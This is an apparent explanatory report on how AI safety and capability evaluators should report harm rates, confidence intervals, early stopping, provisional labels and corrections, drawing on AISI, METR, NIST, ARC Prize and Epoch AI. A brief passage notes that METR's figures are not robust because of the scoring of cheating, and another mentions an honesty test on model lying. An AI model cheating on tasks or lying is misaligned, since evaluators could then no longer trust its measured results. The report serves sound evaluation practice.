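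The grader field similarly shows how much disputed answers could change the score. In the fictitious entry, the score could be anywhere from 2% (8 of 400), if all eight disputed answers are counted as harmless, to 4% (16 of 400), if all are counted as harmful. For a model grader, the evaluator should print its sensitivity and specificity and the size of the human check.

The number of answers used to check a grader matters because small checks are imprecise. Yu and colleagues built an example benchmark on teenagers' mental health, and their model grader matched an expert on 23 of 30 answers (77%). The Wilson interval for that rate is 59% to 88%.

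A model's name is rarely enough to identify the system. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the date and point of access, the numerical precision of the model's weights, the exact system prompt and the version of any grading model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some store its weights at lower precision. The Network also tells evaluators to document the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. A harm rate measured with safeguards off describes the underlying model, so readers who don't know they were off may badly misjudge the finished product.

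A report should give the number of excluded prompts as well as the reasons for excluding them. Readers who know that 20 of the 420 planned prompts are missing can work out how much the exclusions could affect the harm rate. The rate on the full set would be 2.9% if none of the 20 would have drawn a harmful answer, and 7.6% if all of them would have. The timing of the exclusions also matters, because an evaluator who has already read the answers can lower the harm rate by dropping prompts that drew harmful ones.

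The claim field states the limits of the result in words. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 specify which risks they leave out. They advise calling a test result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", since readers may take a probability as a forecast for real use.

### Bars, rounding and summaries

Charts usually show uncertainty as a vertical bar through each point. Some authors draw one standard error on each side and others draw the 95% interval, but the two kinds of bar look the same. For the entry above, the standard-error bar runs from 1.6% to 4.4% and the 95% interval from 1.2% to 7.3%. A reader who mistook the standard-error bar for the 95% interval would wrongly conclude that the harm rate is below 5%.

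Confusing standard-error bars with 95% confidence intervals also affects comparisons. When the bars of two independent, equally precise scores just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if they are standard-error bars and about 0.006 if they are 95% intervals.

Evaluators should draw 95% intervals and identify them in the caption, for example "Bars show 95% Wilson intervals, adjusted for 40 templates; n = 400 prompts". In the announcement of its report on statistical models, NIST used a caption to identify the bars as 95% intervals and state how it calculated them. The caption matters even more when the bars show something else, such as the lowest and highest attempts in AISI's chart of network attacks.

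Miller's format, with the standard error in parentheses under the score, works well for large tests with many passes and failures, but it can mislead when the harm is rare. A reader who sees "3% (1.4)" and adds and subtracts two standard errors will get roughly 0.2% to 5.8%, which understates the upper end by more than a percentage point. Evaluators should print the confidence interval itself in such cases.

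The standard error also determines how far to round. With a standard error of 1.4 points, "3%" is precise enough, and "3.00%" implies precision that the test doesn't have. Rounding loses no information if the report also gives the counts. But when the end of an interval is compared with a safety limit, the evaluator should round it in the less safe direction, because an upper end of 5.2% rounded to 5% would appear to meet a limit of 5%.

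For very small tests, the count should replace the percentage. Readers can see from "3 of 10 attempts" how little data there is, whereas "30%" could come from a thousand attempts. Relative changes are even more misleading, because a fall from two successes in ten to one in ten is a "50% reduction" that chance could easily produce.

The interval belongs in both the main text and the summary, since many officials, executives and journalists read only the summary. One sentence is enough: "The model gave harmful answers to 12 of 400 test prompts (3%; 95% interval 1% to 7%)." If the interval appears only in an appendix, people will quote the 3% without it.

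### What the standards require

Only the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a law. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models whether or not they sign, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the results must be sound within the test itself, carry over to real conditions and be the same when someone repeats the evaluation.

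Nobody can judge reproducibility without an interval and a sample size, though none of these three terms refers to either. If two evaluators each ran the 400-prompt test with 40 new templates, chance alone could make their scores differ by almost 4 points.

The closest US equivalent is AI 800-2, a NIST draft on automated benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft in January 2026, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October.

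According to Princeton University's comment, the draft separates two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items, and warns that the analysis may not account for others, such as prompt format. It tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the variation between runs of each task.

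The international network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. It also isn't binding. One sentence, in a list of common problems under the heading of debugging, says that results should come with "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". The guidance doesn't specify a confidence level or tell evaluators to print the number of items beside the score. Its scope excludes the interpretation of results, refusal tests, agent evaluations and human trials, so it doesn't cover most of the safety scores that need an interval. Evaluators can still use its thorough list of settings to record.

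Kaur's template requires the most statistical detail of these documents. It has 22 fields for a red-team test that found no harm, including the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials, the answers per prompt, the correlation between related prompts and a Clopper-Pearson bound. But it has no field for the grader's error, the model settings, the exclusions or the date. An evaluator who combined the template with the network's guidance would have nearly everything in the entry above.

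In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues present a system that collects published results and shows readers what is missing. They call it permissive because a partly completed card is still useful. The system checks reproducibility mainly through settings such as temperature, the prompt template and the maximum length of an answer, none of which is a sample size or a confidence interval. They class STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, as covering only part of what a report needs.

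NIST is also preparing templates for public documentation of models and datasets, and these templates may become an international standard. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in their July draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, that "shall" only marks what a document must contain before its publisher can claim to follow the standard, and creates no legal duty.

### How often published reports include it

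Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of results from 22 studies of fairness in hiring software. Twenty-one of the sets (75%) had only point estimates. Four had some measure of variability for every result, and one of those used confidence intervals. If the 28 sets were a random sample, the confidence interval around the 75% would be 57% to 87%, but several come from the same study, so that interval is too narrow. Hiring researchers may also report results differently from AI safety researchers.

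Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals, though they don't count how many report them. Ignorance of uncertainty is probably not the main reason intervals are missing, since 198 of the benchmarks acknowledge it in some form, usually as a disclaimer.

Leading developers' own reports may be no better. Kaur's preliminary review of nine of their public documents found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. The scores quoted earlier from three Grok cards also lack intervals, but three cards from one company are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Outside testers have sometimes done better. METR publishes a 95% interval with most of its time horizons, and AISI gives counts, such as 3 of 10, that let readers calculate an interval themselves.

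In the largest audit, which concerns settings, Reuel and colleagues applied their system to 101,843 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the developers had filled in none of the fields for these settings, and the outside parties had filled in 16.6%.

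Missing settings matter less when someone else has run the same test, but for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. Without sample sizes and settings, readers can't tell whether chance or a difference in method caused the gap.

### Cost, clutter and secrecy

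Developers might object to the extra work that some of the template's 22 fields require. Kaur says the template requires only data that a laboratory already holds when it runs the evaluation. That is true of the counts, but some fields require a red team's success rate against a positive control, or a comparison between the test prompts and real traffic. Evaluators can print the counts, version, settings and dates now, and add the measurements that take more work for the scores that decide a release.

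Amironesei and Dunietz note that documentation takes staff time roughly in proportion to its length and can delay a release, although good records can save work later. Reuel and colleagues add that developers have rarely adopted forms that must be filled in by hand, so their own system takes its data from existing records. If an evaluator's test software logs the model version, settings and failed requests for every run, as the international network recommends, a short script can likewise produce most of the entry from those logs.

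A report on a model tested in 20 harm categories can avoid clutter by giving the system, settings and dates once, since these are usually the same for every category. Each category then needs only one line with its count, its interval and anything unusual, such as a different grader. For example, "12/400 (1.2% to 7.3%)" takes up little more room than "3%".

Secrecy is a more serious concern. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results that help customers can also help malicious users. Most of the entry would be little help to an attacker, since nobody can reconstruct a dangerous prompt from a sample size or an interval. But the prompts, the answers and the names of the four templates that succeeded could help one. An evaluator can number the templates instead of describing them and still publish the 40 counts.

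A high harm rate in one category can show attackers where to try, so the developer can withhold the score until the fault is fixed. Meanwhile, the developer can give the complete entry to an outside evaluator, who can confirm that it exists and supports the public claim. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep private test sets under controlled access. In the published entry, the developer should write "withheld" and the reason, since readers may take an empty field to mean that nobody measured the score.

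## When a result is provisional and how to label it

Publishers also have to state beside a score whether the result is final. A result is *provisional* if its publisher expects that it may change for a stated reason. A result is *imprecise* if its interval is wide because the test was small. The result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices is imprecise but final, because the trial has finished and the interval for the ratio of success rates will stay at 0.24 to 2.62. If a developer has sent 10,000 prompts to a model but hasn't yet compared its automated grader with human graders, its result is provisional. The interval may be less than a point wide, but the human check could still halve the score.

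Readers can use an imprecise result now, with its interval, and only a new test would improve it. But they may do better to wait before using a provisional result.

### What can still change

A useful criterion for calling a result provisional is whether the evaluator can name an unfinished step that could change the score enough to affect someone's decision. The possibility of error is too broad a criterion, because any result could turn out to be wrong, so every score would be provisional forever.

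| Reason | Unfinished step | Likely direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Some planned items have not run | Running them | Either, if the order was random |
| The model was not the released version | Testing the released version | Either |
| Nobody has validated the grader | Comparing its grades with human grades | Often down for rare harms, because of false alarms; up if it misses harmful answers |
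| Elicitation is unfinished | Better prompts, tools or a larger budget | Up, for a dangerous capability |
| Nobody independent has checked the result | A repeat by another team | Either, though an unusually good result will probably get worse |
| The score is at the edge of the test's range | Harder or longer tasks | Beyond that edge |

Whether a result is provisional depends on the claim it supports. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated network attack, the model scored 3 of 10. That result is final for the checkpoint AISI tested, but it was provisional as a guide to later versions, and a newer checkpoint scored 6 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully between iterations of one model, without any new release.

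Elicitation is never complete, because somebody could always try another prompt. An evaluator can still report a final result by limiting the claim to a stated level of effort. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per short cyber task, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The capped score is final for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but it understates what the model can do with more.

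A score at the top of the test's range is provisional only if someone is preparing a harder test, as AISI is. Otherwise the evaluator should report a final lower bound, such as "at least eight hours", and explain that the test can't measure higher.

### What early looks do to an interval

An evaluator can often see results before all the planned items have run, and may act on them. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) describes early analyses as common practice in cancer research, where they allow doctors to stop a trial once one treatment is convincingly better. A safety evaluator has a similar reason to look early if the model is already in use.

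A standard 95% interval has its stated coverage only when the evaluator calculates it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each additional check is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur by chance. Suppose two models are equally safe and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level, once halfway through and again at the end. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. With five equally spaced checks, it is about 14%. Five tests on separate data would give 23%, but the rate is lower here because each check includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

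The same figures apply to confidence intervals. Over five looks at the data, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the five 95% intervals misses the true value.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), with exact calculations for results that, like harm scores, have only two outcomes. R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) checked those calculations with 10,000 simulations, and nearly all of the simulated values agreed with the originals to the first significant figure. In 1974, McPherson put the false-alarm rate for ten looks at the data at nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

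Checking interim results makes the final interval unreliable if the evaluator stops early because the results look good, or adds prompts because they look bad. If the evaluator always runs all 400 prompts, checking does not affect the interval.

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 3%, and its developer stops after 150 prompts if two or fewer answers are harmful. About one run in six will stop there. The average harm rate in those runs will be 1.1%, little more than a third of the true rate. The developer could honestly describe each of them as a test of 150 prompts, and readers could not tell that the test would have continued if more answers had been harmful.

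### Planning for early looks

The simplest remedy is a fixed stopping rule. The evaluator writes down the number of items before the run and completes them all, whatever the early results show. The evaluator can still publish an interim score, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether to continue.

An evaluator who wants the option to stop early can use *group-sequential limits*, which spread the 5% error rate across a planned number of looks at the data. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same stricter significance level at every look.

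| Looks | False alarms with 5% at each look | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% | Width of each interval compared with a single look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% | 1.30 |

McPherson's own figure for ten looks was 1.07%, and he stressed that the protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. With five looks, the first result must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero but the last only 2.04, so the final interval is only 4% wider than usual. This method suits an evaluator who expects to finish the test and would stop only for an extreme early result.

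These limits assume roughly normal data, which is a poor assumption when only a handful of answers are harmful. The evaluator can instead divide the 5% equally among the looks and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval at each look. With two looks, each interval has a confidence level of 97.5%.

A *confidence sequence* removes the need to plan the looks. It is a series of intervals, one after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. For a harm rate, a simple version works as follows:

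1. Take a candidate harm rate p and calculate the probability of exactly k harmful answers in n independent trials at that rate.
2. Calculate the average of the same probability over all rates from 0% to 100%, which is 1/(n + 1).
3. Divide the average by the probability at p, and keep p in the interval if the result is below 20.

If p is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate, however long the test runs.

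This protection makes the interval wider. The next table shows a hypothetical example with 400 unrelated prompts in random order, with 2 harmful answers in the first 150 and 12 in total.

| Method | After 150 prompts (2 harmful) | After 400 prompts (12 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one look | 0.2% to 4.7% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two planned looks | 0.1% to 5.3% | 1.4% to 5.5% |
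| Confidence sequence, any number of looks | 0.02% to 8.0% | 0.8% to 7.3% |

The confidence sequence is about three quarters wider than the single-look interval, partly because it averages over all rates equally, even implausible ones such as 60%. An evaluator who expects a low rate can weight the average towards low rates before the run. With a Beta(1, 30) distribution, whose mean is about 3%, the interval after 150 prompts is 0.08% to 5.7%. The guarantee holds even if the expectation is wrong, but the interval may then be wider.

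These differences can determine whether a model is released. If the developer has promised a harm rate below 5%, only the single-look interval after 150 prompts is entirely below that limit. In this example, the interval from the full test isn't entirely below it either.

Some statisticians reject adjusting for repeated looks altogether. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Peter Armitage, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates over repeated looks are the wrong basis for interpreting data. He favoured the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on the observed data, not on the stopping plan. Two harmful answers in 150 would then be the same evidence whether the evaluator had looked once or fifty times. A Bayesian credible interval is likewise unaffected by the number of looks, and with a uniform prior it is 0.4% to 4.7% here.

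Anscombe's argument is strong for an analyst who trusts the prior and has no interest in the result. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in the result and controls when the test stops. A regulator reviewing that result needs to know how often the procedure would clear an unsafe model. The credible interval doesn't guarantee a limit on that rate, so the adjustment is worth making for release decisions.

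### How statistical offices mark their figures

Government statisticians have long published figures before they were final, and have standard labels for them. SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistical data, gives each value a status code. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) reserves "provisional" for values that the agency produced by its standard method but "almost certainly" expects to revise. This definition is stricter than the one above, which requires only that the result may change.

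The list has separate codes for low reliability, unvalidated values, experimental methods and breaks in a series. A value without a code counts as normal, which in SDMX usually means that the agency is confident in it and expects no dramatic revision. An evaluator who leaves the status field blank may therefore imply that confidence without intending to.

The European Union's statistical office prints similar flags beside individual values. Eurostat's *Tutorial:Symbols and abbreviations* (2024) lists "p" for provisional, "u" for low reliability and "b" for a break in the series, and Eurostat kept all three when it reorganised its flags in January 2025. They transfer easily to AI evaluations:

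| Eurostat flag | Equivalent in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| p (provisional) | 150 of 400 planned prompts so far |
| u (low reliability) | 3 of 10 attempts, with no more planned |
| b (break in series) | A new scoring rule, grader or set of prompts, so the score isn't comparable with earlier ones |

SpaceXAI's revised honesty test for Grok 4.6, which stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, would need a "b" for a break in the series. A result can carry several flags. Eurostat advises against overloading tables with flags but says never to omit the one for a break in a series. It also asks writers to consider whether a flag on one country's value should appear on the EU total. Similarly, an average over 20 harm categories is provisional if the score for one important category is provisional.

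The label on a provisional figure can include the date of the next estimate, as in Eurostat's early GDP releases. In its first estimate for the last quarter of 2025, Eurostat stated that the next estimates would appear on 13 February 2026 and that the figures might change.

UK producers of official statistics label figures "official statistics in development" when the methods behind them are still being tested. The term replaced "experimental statistics" in September 2023. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), typical reasons for the label include partial coverage and methods that may still change. Both reasons would apply to a new agent test that has only two of its five planned task types.

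The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) describes the "in development" label as temporary and requires a published plan that sets out "who, why, what, when". The regulator's *Official Statistics in Development* lists the possible outcomes of the review: the producer drops the label, stops publishing the figures, or continues the development because the evidence is still insufficient. The regulator also requires figures in development to already be a meaningful measure of their subject and good enough to use, so a producer can't use the label to excuse a test that measures the wrong thing.

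### The US rule for withholding a percentage

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) deals with imprecision in a different way and withholds some percentages altogether. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rule, which uses the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval:

1. Withhold the percentage if the sample size, or the effective sample size, is below 30.
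2. Withhold it if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
3. Publish it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide and there is at least one event. With no events, send it to a reviewer.
4. For widths in between, withhold it if the interval is more than 1.3 times as wide as the percentage itself.

Some complex surveys need a further check. For simple evaluation results, the steps above are enough.

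| Result | Interval | Width | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% | 58.6 points | Withhold: fewer than 30 trials |
| 22 of 50 | 30.0% to 58.7% | 28.7 points | Publish: 0.65 times the score |
| 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 7.9 points | Withhold: 2.6 times the score |
| 2 of 150 | 0.2% to 4.7% | 4.6 points | Publish |

AISI's result of 3 out of 10 fails the rule at the first step. The result of 22 out of 50 dangerous tasks passes, but its interval is almost as wide as the rule allows, too wide to tell whether the model is above or below a 50% limit. A result that passes can therefore be published as a percentage but may still be too imprecise to base a decision on.

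The fourth step works poorly for rare harms. It would require withholding a result of 3 harmful answers in 100, although the interval's upper end of 8.5% may be what a regulator needs to see. The result of 12 harmful answers to 400 reworded prompts would also be withheld, because with an effective sample size of 143 the interval is about twice as wide as the score. Yet a developer could publish the same 3 in 100 as a 97% pass rate, because the interval's width of 7.9 points is small compared with 97%. NCHS then requires a footnote warning that the complement, here the harm rate, may be unreliable.

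The rule also doesn't detect provisional results. The 2 of 150 passes even if the evaluator is about to run 250 more prompts.

NCHS designed the rule partly for large reports with no room for intervals beside the estimates. In shorter reports, its analysts may publish an unreliable percentage if they justify it and add a footnote. AI evaluators usually have room for an interval, so they should use the thresholds to decide when to print the count instead of the percentage, not whether to report the result.

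### Wording in AI evaluations

AI evaluation appears to have no agreed equivalent of these flags. NIST wrote in early 2026 that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". Evaluators therefore choose their own wording, and readers have to interpret each case.

AISI wrote in May 2026 that it was "too early to tell" whether the jump in cyber ability from two recent models marked a new pace of progress. The caution was reasonable because AISI had already shortened its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling, from every 8 months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February. The phrase applies to the trend, not to the models' scores. AISI gave its reasons but no date or result that would settle the question. It couldn't know when the next models would arrive, but a label can name an event instead of a date, such as "we will update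 this estimate after testing the next two leading models".

METR describes its GPT-5.6 Sol figures as not robust, which alerts readers to the scoring of cheating but leaves them unsure whether better figures are coming. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers call their own findings "preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks". Readers can guess from this reason what would improve the findings, but the researchers give no date for an update. They also want evaluators not to present single-run results as proof of reliable capability, which is in effect a rule about when a claim is premature.

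ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI systems, labels a score "verified" only if it comes from its own official process on hidden tasks. In its testing policy, it allows its badge only beside verified scores and asks other researchers to state clearly that their results are not verified. It also labels which of two software setups produced each score on its newest test. For unreleased models, it publishes results within 30 days of the public release, so a model may lack a verified score at launch only because the result has not been published yet.

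Verification means that an independent party measured the score, but a verified score can still have a wide confidence interval. ARC Prize, for example, uses only a single run. Readers therefore need to see the interval beside the verification badge.

### A label that works

A useful label gives the status, the reason, the number of trials done and planned, what could change and in which direction, and the date of the final figure. For the evaluator with 2 harmful answers in the first 150 of 400 prompts, it could read:

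> Provisional: This score is based on 150 of 400 prompts, run in random order. The model gave 2 harmful answers (1.3%; 95% Wilson interval 0.4% to 4.7%, not adjusted for checking results early). After the remaining 250 prompts, the score will probably be between 0.5% and 4.0%. The final figure is due on 30 October 2026.

The interval of 0.4% to 4.7% is an estimate of the true harm rate, while the range of 0.5% to 4.0% is a prediction of the final score, which will include the first 150 answers. With a uniform prior, there is a 98% chance that no more than 14 of the remaining 250 answers will be harmful. The final count of harmful answers would then be between 2 and 16 out of 400.

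Both ranges assume that the evaluation ran in random order. If the evaluator ran the easiest categories first, the label should name the missing categories and warn that the score will probably rise. If the grader is also unvalidated, the label should give that as a second reason, with its own date, such as "A human check of the grader is due on 6 November. Correcting missed harms would raise the score, and correcting false alarms would lower it." The prediction of 0.5% to 4.0% assumes correct grades, and the evaluator should say so.

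The label also needs a short form for tables and summaries, such as "2/150, provisional; final due 30 October", because few people will copy all four sentences. The short form keeps the count and the due date, so readers know when to look for a newer figure.

### How labels fail

The most common weak label is "preliminary" with no explanation. Readers can't tell from it whether the evaluator still has to run most of the prompts or only has to correct the spelling in an appendix. The word has no fixed meaning even in official statistics. Portugal's statistical office, INE, uses one sign for preliminary values and another for provisional ones, so a reader who treated the two words as synonyms would misread its tables.

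A label can also get lost when somebody shares a chart without the surrounding article. Eurostat prefers to put the explanation in a footnote directly below the table, so that the table makes sense to someone who follows a link to it alone. A footnote may be cropped out of an image, so the safest place for the label is inside the plotting area, with the word "provisional" next to the point and a hollow marker instead of a solid one. The data file needs its own status column, because software that imports the scores won't import the caption.

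Some provisional labels have no expiry date. If the evaluator misses the due date for the final score and says nothing, people will continue to cite the provisional figure, and after a year or two they will treat it as final. The evaluator can prevent this by adding an expiry date to the label, such as "Do not cite this figure after 30 October 2026." The evaluator then has to publish the final score, extend the date with a reason, or withdraw the figure.

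An evaluator can also overuse the label. If every score in a report is "provisional", readers can't tell which ones are likely to change, and a developer can dismiss any unwelcome result as unfinished. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation tells producers of official statistics not to use the "in development" label for relatively minor changes. Under its *Guidance on producing official statistics in development*, the main consideration is whether users need the warning to use the figures appropriately.

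### Early warnings and early reassurance

Suppose a model already in use, with a promised limit of 5%, had given 9 harmful answers to the first 150 prompts instead of 2. The score is 6%, with an interval from 3.2% to 11.0%. With a uniform prior, there is a 78% probability that the true harm rate is above the limit. The evaluator has to decide whether to publish now or wait for the other 250 prompts.

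*NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, 2022) discusses a similar question, whether to publish unreliable health statistics. The arguments for publishing are that an imprecise estimate can still be informative and that people may have to make decisions about small groups for which good data will never exist. The arguments against are that infographics and social media posts often have no room for a measure of precision and that misinterpreted figures can damage the agency's reputation.

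Both arguments apply to AI evaluations, but an early warning has a further advantage because users will keep receiving dangerous answers while the evaluator waits. An operator who learns of the problem can restrict the model for a week and lift the restriction if the final score is lower. A warning can also show attackers where to attack, so the evaluator should tell the developer first.

Some early findings are already final. If the model has given usable instructions for a weapon and a second person has reproduced and confirmed the answer, the remaining prompts can change only the measured rate of such answers. The evaluator should report the confirmed finding immediately as final and label the rate as provisional.

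The strongest argument for waiting is that false alarms make later warnings less credible. An evaluator who publishes early only when the results look alarming will also overstate the danger on average, just as a developer who stops testing at a good result understates it. Publishing interim results on dates fixed in advance, regardless of the findings, removes that bias. If a test will finish tomorrow, an evaluator rarely has reason to publish early unless the finding is severe.

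Early reassurance deserves stricter treatment than an early warning, because a mistake is harder to undo. A developer can lift a restriction if the warning behind it turns out to be wrong. But by the time a reassurance proves wrong, users may already have received dangerous help, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't take them back. The developer also usually wants to release the model, so it has a motive to stop testing while the score looks good.

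Suppose 2 of the first 150 answers in a 400-answer test are harmful, and the developer plans to release the model if the upper end of the final Clopper-Pearson interval is below 5%. This condition allows at most 11 harmful answers in 400. With a uniform prior, the chance that the full test will meet it is 89%. If the developer released the model now because 89% seemed high enough, there would be about a one in nine chance that the model would have failed the full test.

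A developer could object that delay keeps a better product from users and that competitors may release less careful ones in the meantime. This objection is weak when the missing step is 250 more prompts, which may take only a few hours. It is stronger for a human trial that takes eight weeks or an agent test in which every attempt is expensive. In those cases, the developer should plan an interim decision before the test begins and use limits that allow for it.

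A reassuring provisional result can therefore support a full release in two situations. The first is when the developer set a rule for early looks before the run and the adjusted interval is entirely within the limit. The 2 of 150 result doesn't qualify, because with two planned looks the upper end of its interval is 5.3%. The second is when the unfinished step can no longer change the verdict. For example, if a model has given 2 harmful answers after 391 prompts, the last 9 prompts could raise the total to at most 11, and the model would still pass.

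Neither exception helps if the doubt is about something other than the number of prompts. A confidence sequence doesn't correct for an unvalidated grader, and a good score for an early checkpoint doesn't show that the released version is safe. The developer has to validate the grader and test the final version before a full release. Until then, a provisional score may justify a smaller, reversible step, such as access for a few hundred monitored users, if the worst plausible harm rate would be tolerable at that scale.

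## Revising, correcting and withdrawing published scores

After running the other 250 prompts, the evaluator that found 2 harmful answers in the first 150 publishes the final score on the promised date, replacing the provisional one. Readers expect this change, so a short notice is enough. Other changes surprise them and need more explanation.

| Event | What the notice should contain | What happens to the old value |
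|---|---|---|
| Planned update of a provisional score | The final score, with an explanation if it falls outside the predicted range | Stays in the revision record |
| Correction of an error | The mistake, the scores it affected, and their old and new values | Stays visible, marked "corrected" |
| Change of method | A new version number and new scores for some earlier systems | Stays as a separate series |
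| Withdrawal | The reason and the claims that have lost their support | Stays visible, marked "withdrawn", with no replacement |

A publisher that describes a correction as a change of method hides the fact that its earlier score was wrong.

The real cases below all come from tests of ability, not refusal or harm. SpaceXAI did revise a safety test, its honesty test for Grok 4.6, but it was changing the method rather than correcting an error.

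### METR's modelling mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves behind its time horizons. It meant to choose the curve that made each model's results most likely. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its code instead maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²

where β is the steepness of the curve and C was 10. The β² term penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models the mistake tended to shorten the horizon, so it probably made progress look slightly faster than it was.

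METR announced the fix in one dated line on its tracker, without giving old or new values. The full explanation followed 17 days later, with a chart of every model's horizon before and after. The tracker still calls the series "Time Horizon 1.1", as it did before the fix, so two people can quote different 1.1 values for the same model. METR had handled a planned change more clearly in January, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks. It gave that change a new version number, and the old series is still available on the tracker.

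Readers can't directly compare figures from before 3 March with later ones. If an older model had an uncorrected horizon of 10 hours and a newer one has a corrected horizon of 9, the newer model may still have the longer horizon, because the correction could lower the older figure to 8.

METR's published intervals were wide enough to cover the change. For Claude Opus 4.5, even a 20% cut would lower the horizon from 320 to 256 minutes, which is still well above the interval's lower end of 170 minutes. But every bootstrap resample used the same faulty formula, so a much larger test would have given a narrow interval around the wrong value.

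### ARC Prize's new human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that a player must work out without instructions. A model's score on each level it completes is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline. When the test launched in March 2026, h was the number of actions the second-best human tester took, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%.

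Soon afterwards, on 14 April, ARC Prize changed the scoring rule to define h as the median human's action count and raised the cap on each level to 1.15 times the human baseline (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). Because the formula squares the ratio, a modest change in h has a large effect on the score. If the second-best human needed 10 actions and the median human needed 14, the score of a model that took 100 actions would rise from 1% to almost 2%.

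ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives sensible reasons for the change. For example, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach. The post describes the net effect as a "marginal" increase of half a percentage point. That is small for a human who scores 90%, but it is more than the score of any model in the launch table, all of which were below 0.4%. The post doesn't list old and new scores for individual models, so readers can't tell from it whether the ranking changed.

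The launch table has no intervals, although a very small change in results could have altered the ranking. The underlying test has 55 games. In a game with five levels, finishing only the introductory level as efficiently as the baseline human earns one fifteenth of that game's score. This adds 0.12 points to the total, which was the entire gap between Gemini and Opus. Both scores were correct under the original rule, but intervals would have helped readers see that the order was uncertain.

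### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate of the true share. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised updated scores after a human review. It released the corrected set on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

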